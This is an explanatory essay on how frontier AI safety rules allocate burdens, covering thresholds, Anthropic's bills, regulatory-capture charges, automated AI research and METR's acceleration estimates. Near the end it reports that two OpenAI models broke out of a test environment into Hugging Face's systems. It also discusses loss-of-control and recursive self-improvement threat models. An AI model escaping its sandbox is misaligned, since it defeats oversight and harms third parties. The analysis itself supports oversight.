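The computing power used to train a model is the easiest criterion to measure. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion word-pieces takes about 10²⁵ operations, the point at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Developers can estimate this before training starts, so a regulator need not wait for the finished model. But the threshold exempts anyone who reaches the same ability with less computing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested computing power only as a first filter, because better data and algorithms can also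 improve a model.

Capability thresholds follow the hazard more closely. A company tests whether a model can, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it can. The tests miss any ability that nobody thought to check, and the company that wants to sell the model usually runs them. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds shared across the industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

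A rule that lists specific harms does not cover any others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed four in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Three years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had also included chemical weapons and personalised disinformation among their examples. Anthropic said it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also names "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but the company's list does not include job losses. That omission is defensible, because testing a model for catastrophic abilities would not protect anyone's job, but it means the list leaves out the harm most closely tied to selling the product.

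Thresholds for company size exempt startups and universities. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Rules that distinguish between open and closed models can favour either. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove its safeguards, which is the argument for treating open models as more dangerous. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues instead for a legal safe harbour for open-weight developers, because Chinese companies now dominate that market. Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the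 public, while exempting models they keep to themselves.

### Early lines, 2017 to 2023

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was to place strict safety measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. Others covered privacy, shared prosperity, and cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles did not forbid any particular experiment or assign anyone to check compliance.

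In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) compare these principles with the biologists' 1975 conference. They argue that the process restricted public engagement, strengthened industry's control over AI governance, and set an agenda that promoted longtermism, the view that safeguarding the far future is a moral priority.

The criticism that the public was excluded is the easiest to support. Participants came by invitation, and a principle needed the agreement of 90% of them but of nobody outside the group. The claim about longtermism fits the text less well, because only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues, while 13 concern ethics and values. Whether industry gained control depends on what would have happened without the principles. They placed almost no burden on companies, so companies benefited if the principles delayed legislation, but it is hard to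 show that any legislature was about to act in 2017. Since there was hardly any burden to shift, ethics-washing is the better charge against the principles.

The institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The burden would have fallen on OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and on the few rivals able to surpass it, but no leading company paused. Many of the signatories were academics who could not have trained such a model. Elon Musk, who could have, also signed, and he announced his own AI company that July. The threshold looks convenient for the people who signed, but it also followed from their view that the danger lay in models stronger than any yet built.

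*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared a few months later. Seven of its 24 authors, including three of the six who had led the work, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that the models then on the market did not yet seem to have such dangerous abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

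This spared the products that some of the authors' employers were selling, but the next generation would come largely from the same companies. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and they discussed licences for releasing models and possibly for developing them. They also exempted narrow models, even dangerous ones. As an example, they cited a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for poisons, which produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They thought more targeted laws should deal with such systems. A group trying to push the burden onto neighbouring fields would have been unlikely to exempt this one. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and said it was not their role to settle the exact scope.

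### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that uses capability thresholds to decide which of their own models need stronger safeguards, but the thresholds differ between companies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's policy at the time set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which the company now wants the law to cover.

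The size of the harm that counts also varies. OpenAI's 2025 version defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's frontier AI law, passed the same year, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but it allows the least careful competitor to influence how strict OpenAI's requirements are.

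A company's own safety policy binds only that company, so the worry here is that it will be too lenient. Legislators have since built on these policies. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and documents on each model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposes adding a yearly certificate that the developer has followed its framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. The developer would still write the framework and describe its process for changing it, and an outside evaluator would review the risk reports.

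### Anthropic's proposals for law

Anthropic put forward three versions of its ideas for legislation in 2026. The first, the *Advanced AI Framework*, came out in June. It would require covered developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly engage an independent evaluator who could see the unredacted report and test the most capable models. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic offered a range of options for who may stop a dangerous model and suggested that legislators could start with a light one.

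Some of these duties would be lighter in practice than on paper because, as Anthropic conceded, a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the proposal lists its obligations without stating that they must be met in order or what must be in place first.

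In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from the developer's control might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An evaluator, whom the developer could pay, would report such a danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge.

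Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the thresholds came directly from California law, that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours stricter rules, replied that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He thought the draft looked like a choice to put business interests first, but it could equally have been an attempt to write something Congress would pass. The public learned of the draft from a leak. This gives some support to Blue and Hogan's complaint about participation, although companies often share draft bills privately.

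Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a wider law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

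This line covers the company's own laboratory much more fully than the October draft did. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He left his company exposed to state law and liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued.

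Anthropic also restricted its own work before any law required it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on its successors. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic will accept a heavier burden if its rivals must bear it too. A company would behave this way if it wanted safety but feared losing the race, or if it was ahead and wanted to stay there.

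### The proposals compared

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, opposes any advance approval and would rely on product liability instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Developers would decide for themselves what is safe and pay damages if they got it wrong.

| Author | What is dangerous | What is exempt | Who pays |
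|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar participants, 2017 | Self-improving systems, arms races and other broad dangers | All specific research | Nobody in particular |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | GPT-4 and weaker models | OpenAI and its closest rivals |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | General models that could cause severe harm | Models then in use; narrow models | Developers of the next generation |
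| OpenAI's own framework, 2025 | Its own models that cross its thresholds | Its models below the thresholds | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Four catastrophic risks from models above 10²⁵ operations | Smaller companies; other harms | Large developers, with some public money for evaluators |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 (power to block) | Models that could cause $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Smaller harms; harms by other routes | Developers; the Commerce Department, which must prove its case |
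| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier models, including internal ones, and rapid progress | Models behind the frontier | Frontier companies; Chinese developers, through export controls |
| Gold, September 2026 | Closed models on public sale | Internal models | Companies that sell closed models |
| Sacks, September 2026 | Products that have caused harm | Every model, until it does harm | Companies that lose in court; victims who cannot recover their losses |

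Sacks's alternative, liability, also favours small companies. A company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $100 million in damage or $10 billion. Liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the larger accident, and the victims bear the damage it cannot pay for.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. Companies that build many small custom models would have to repeat the work for each one.

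Sacks mainly objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that this is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models. A rough calculation supports his objection. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train models in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise, while 10²⁷ cost about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's chosen threshold is also ten times lower than the 10²⁶ in California's law.

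But Anthropic's June test has a size requirement as well as a computing requirement, so a startup that spends $14 million on a model is exempt until it also passes one of the size thresholds. Sacks's claim is consistent with this exemption, since he wrote in October that the bill would "eventually" sweep in most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Computing gets cheaper and successful companies grow, so more of them would meet both requirements each year. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually, which could prevent this if the agency raises the thresholds in time.

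Another reply, which VandeHei and Allen attribute to safety advocates, is that small models are risky too, particularly if people can download and alter them. That may be true, but it undercuts the first reply. If small developers are dangerous, a size threshold exempts the wrong companies. If they are not, a computing threshold set far below the frontier is hard to justify.

The arithmetic behind the fixed-cost argument is sound. Suppose two companies are covered, and each spends $30 million a year on evaluators, reports and security. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion a year and 5% for one that earns $600 million. If the smaller company causes 10% of the expected harm but bears half the total cost, its burden ratio is 5, and the larger company's is 0.56. The line would therefore shift the burden onto the smaller company, even though the larger company fully complies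 with its own rule. A third company that earns $400 million and spends little on research would not be covered, so it would pay nothing.

Payments into a common fund could solve this problem if they rose with revenue. Larger fines for larger companies would not, because the cost comes from complying with the rules. Anthropic lists pooled funding for evaluators among its options, mainly to keep the evaluators independent. If the largest companies offered to provide most of the money, that would be good evidence that they are not trying to burden their smaller competitors.

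Critics of Anthropic also point to its commercial position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. If every company must wait equally long, the leader stays ahead. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage. Amodei acknowledged in September that advocating regulation gets his company accused of regulatory capture, and later argued that voluntary rules fail if even one company defects, as the nuclear physicists found in 1939.

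Sacks also has an interest of his own, because he is a venture capitalist and his profession depends on startups. He said that it is up to developers to make their products safe and that fear of AI was becoming a panic, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). That is an argument for self-regulation, which would let the large companies he accuses of regulatory capture write their own rules.

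### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the executives' public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. If the subscribers are right, customers carry part of the burden of a slowdown, because they get weaker products than they would have under competition, and they had no say in the decision.

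Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals, but not private agreements to hold back products. The subscribers would therefore need more than the public statements to prove an agreement. Having Congress set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

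### Open-weight developers and academics

In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models against a possible federal ban. OpenAI and Google signed it days later, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Masnick (2026) argues on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic says it opposes a ban but wants to prohibit everything that makes open models good.

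Anthropic's June proposal has no separate rule for open models, but their developers would find several of its provisions harder to meet. One option would let an agency act if a model poses a significant catastrophic risk "even taking active safeguards into account". A company that keeps its weights private can count its filters and user monitoring as safeguards, but an open-weight developer can't rely on either once the weights are public, so of two equally capable models the open one is more likely to fail this test. The agency could also order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which an open-weight developer can't do after people have downloaded it.

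The extra burden may well be proportionate. Safeguards that users can remove are a hazard, and a rule that ignored this would favour open developers. But the danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is freely available, stopping another one prevents little harm, and its developer loses the whole product. A fair test would count only the risk a release adds to that from models already available.

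Chinese developers would bear a different burden. Amodei wants to block chip exports to China, bar Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He argues that this would let democracies slow down safely. These measures depend on the developer's country rather than the safety of a particular model, much like the American ban on funding life-science research in listed countries. They would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors.

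Academics avoid the direct costs, because no university laboratory comes near Anthropic's revenue or spending thresholds. But a rule would still harm academic research indirectly if it led companies to publish the weights of fewer models. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, or to train it to misbehave in order to test safeguards. Few can afford to train a large model themselves, so they rely on those whose weights companies have published.

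### Evidence that would decide the question

The argument over cost so far rests mostly on the reasoning that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Companies of different sizes already have to comply with the European and Californian rules, and their accounts could show what share of research spending goes on compliance. If the share is much higher in smaller companies and they cause little of the expected harm, Sacks is right about the effect, whatever Anthropic intended. Counting the companies covered at 10²⁵ and at 10²⁶ operations, with and without the exemption for small firms, would show how much of his complaint still applies when those firms are exempt.

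The harm is more difficult to estimate. Records of misuse would need to show whether the model was open or closed, and whether the attacker could have done the same with an older model. Even then, they would reveal little about catastrophes that have not happened. Researchers could more easily observe how the number and strength of open-weight releases changed after a law took effect, especially if they could compare developers in places without the law.

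Anthropic's future conduct would help show whether safety or commercial interest explains its policy positions. If it fell behind its competitors and still supported the same pace for everyone, or began to publish its models' weights and still supported strict tests for open models, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation. If in either situation it asked for looser limits without new evidence about the hazard, the critics would have a strong case.

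## Automated AI research: a danger inside the laboratories' own work

AI companies have begun to use their systems to write code, run experiments and help train the next systems. Each generation could arrive faster than the last, until nobody has time to test a model properly before it starts helping to build its replacement. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

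Automated AI research is the hardest test of whether AI companies write rules to protect themselves, because the danger comes from how they now work. Rules about it mostly restrict the few companies that build frontier models, in the work from which they expect to gain most, whereas a rule about open-weight models can burden a competitor. If the companies only wanted to protect themselves, they would leave the danger out of their rules, define it too narrowly for anything to qualify, or report that they had found no sign of it. They could also admit the danger and carry on as before, so it matters whether they name it, who measures it, and whether any work stops when they cross the line.

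### What 25 researchers said

Berg complained that biologists saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found something closer to the reverse. They had invited 182. Seven of the 25 came from a search for papers on the subject, eight from related conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, and the other five worked for nonprofits, a startup or large technology companies.

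Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to adapt. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Others, mostly academics, accepted the possibility but were not very worried. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field.

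The company researchers may have known more, since they use new models before anyone else does. Participants also pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The last point complicates any comparison with Asilomar, because an AI company that warns that its models may soon do its researchers' jobs is also advertising those models, while a biologist in 1975 gained nothing by telling a funder that the laboratory's bacteria might start an epidemic.

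Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Participants were split, and even supporters saw problems. A more precisely defined limit may have less to do with the danger. Companies' compliance would be hard to verify, and a limit could come too early or too late. Five participants clearly preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits.

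Researchers who do the work may prefer reporting to prohibition for reasons other than its lighter burden on them. Field and colleagues linked the dispute about explosive growth to where people worked, but did not draw that link for the dispute about red lines. They quoted seven people on red lines, five current or former company researchers and two nonprofit researchers, and the nonprofit researchers also had doubts.

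The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously, since about one in seven of those invited agreed to take part. One author did most of the coding alone. The team used Claude, a product of one of the companies concerned, to sort the transcripts into categories for the comparisons between groups.

### Naming the danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety frameworks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

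On 28 July, employees warned of the danger in a joint public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's signatory list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* identifies the signatories as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

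Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the letter's argument that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need to buy time. The signatories argue that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

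In their 1974 letter, the biologists asked scientists to immediately stop two types of experiment, including some of their own. The AI employees gave up nothing by signing, except perhaps some goodwill at work, which may be why nearly a quarter of them withheld their names. Their argument about competition is still sound. Szilard's 1939 plan failed for the same reason, and far more money depends on being first in AI than ever did in nuclear physics before the war. But the AI employees mainly ask governments to act, and their letter doesn't show whether they would accept a slowdown once the tools existed.

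### What counts as too fast

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of crossing the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that models gain as much in one year as they would otherwise have gained in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

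Doubling the pace of improvement requires much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from better methods must triple to three units for the total to double from two units to four.

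Finding new methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the output of new methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates that it would take roughly four to nine times as much at the start. Because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, she thinks sustaining it may take about ten times as much.

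The third version of Anthropic's policy, announced in February 2026, defined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and a small update specified the progress of AI. In an internal survey that March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, The Decoder reported, although Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the threshold had referred to productivity, the company would probably have crossed it that spring.

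There are good reasons for the reading Anthropic chose. The hazard comes from models improving faster than safeguards, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But a threshold meant as an early warning comes rather late if researchers are already working at several times their natural speed when their company reaches it.

OpenAI's highest threshold is further away still. The 2025 version of its framework set it at either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months. A lower threshold was equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An intern is presumably junior to a mid-career engineer,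 so the name alone does not show whether OpenAI had crossed even the lower threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. A doubling of the pace of progress might therefore cross the thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but fall well short of OpenAI's highest.

### METR's measurements

Anthropic has let outsiders check its figures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

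Anthropic later gave METR much more information. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied training data, staffing records and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask for access to the models, and Anthropic did not offer it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) report how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

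| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8, allowing for uncertainty in the scores) |
| Same index, other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

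Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies within the main range, so the index alone cannot show whether the company has crossed it. The result is also weaker evidence about research problems with no clear answer to grade. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. By that estimate, if the pace has exactly doubled, models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

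An outsider could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included, and Anthropic decides who sees those models.

Anthropic also decided what METR could publish. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

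The explanation is believable, because a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help anyone trying to do the same. The description would also be commercially valuable, so secrecy serves both safety and profit. Physicists had a similar problem in 1940, and Breit's committee solved part of it by having people other than the authors decide which papers to withhold. Anthropic made that decision itself. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment, which would allow an outside check without giving the details to competitors.

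### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report shows most clearly the gap between what the company knew and what it published. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded 2.

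METR calculated that one of the report's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, so readers can't judge from it how close the company was to its threshold. The scientists Gieryn studied selected among true statements in the same way.

The understatement was limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

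### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

Anthropic revised its answer twice in about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. By 2 November it said this kind of late discovery had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build.

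The company added that it was not relying on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about where the research is heading.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the self-protection argument. A company that wanted to find nothing could have pointed to the wide range of METR's estimates and waited for better data. Anthropic instead acted on its expectations, which part of its definition allowed. That makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them.

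A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic, by relying on expectations, avoided saying whether it had already crossed the line, perhaps before or soon after the August report. Cotra thought on 6 November that it had. Nobody outside the company can check the forecasts, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. It also had a legal reason to be frank in the prospectus, because investors can sue companies that leave out a material risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

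### What stops

Anthropic's policy commits the company to more safety work once it crosses its threshold, but not to any delay. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap. These include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

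Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer, describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now has a strong commercial reason not to stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a real delay only if Congress required it of everyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a slowdown by one country far too little and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

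The weak consequences may help explain why Anthropic was willing to say it had met its threshold. OpenAI has made a stronger promise, to pause development at its highest tier of risk until it has better controls. In July 2026 two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts told Fortune that this may have crossed into the highest tier, but Nolan reported that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The breakout was a security failure, not a case of automated research, and the experts may have been wrong. But it illustrates a problem with thresholds that companies police themselves. If a company has to stop when it crosses a threshold, it has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it, so measurement by somebody else becomes more important as the consequences get stricter.

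## Who does the work that frontier AI's safety rules leave to others

AI companies' thresholds bind the companies, but much of the work of coping with frontier AI falls to outsiders, including volunteers who repair software, network operators, DNA manufacturers, mathematicians and website owners. Some of this work comes from rules that set outsiders a deadline or rely on a check that only they can make. Other work is a side effect of better AI and would exist without any safety rule. Such a side effect isn't a burden-shifting line, because nobody drew one, but the companies may still owe something for it.

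### Software maintainers

Anyone may read and reuse open-source software, and a great many commercial products contain some. Its maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide which changes to accept. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure important software access to Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The aim was to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

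| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck reached a lower figure from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts and finds that the 217 are part of Anthropic's 629, which includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whatever its status in the ledger. Maintainers had therefore fixed either 4% or 12% of the reported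 flaws, depending on the count. Both percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries since early September and many maintainers had probably had less than two months to respond. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Maintainers have to check reports before they can fix anything. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false alarms. Some went to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends such findings to projects that sign up.

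The quality of these reports is disputed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of the 34 he had published by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. But professional testers who examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner judged only one invalid. Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who considered Anthropic's reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

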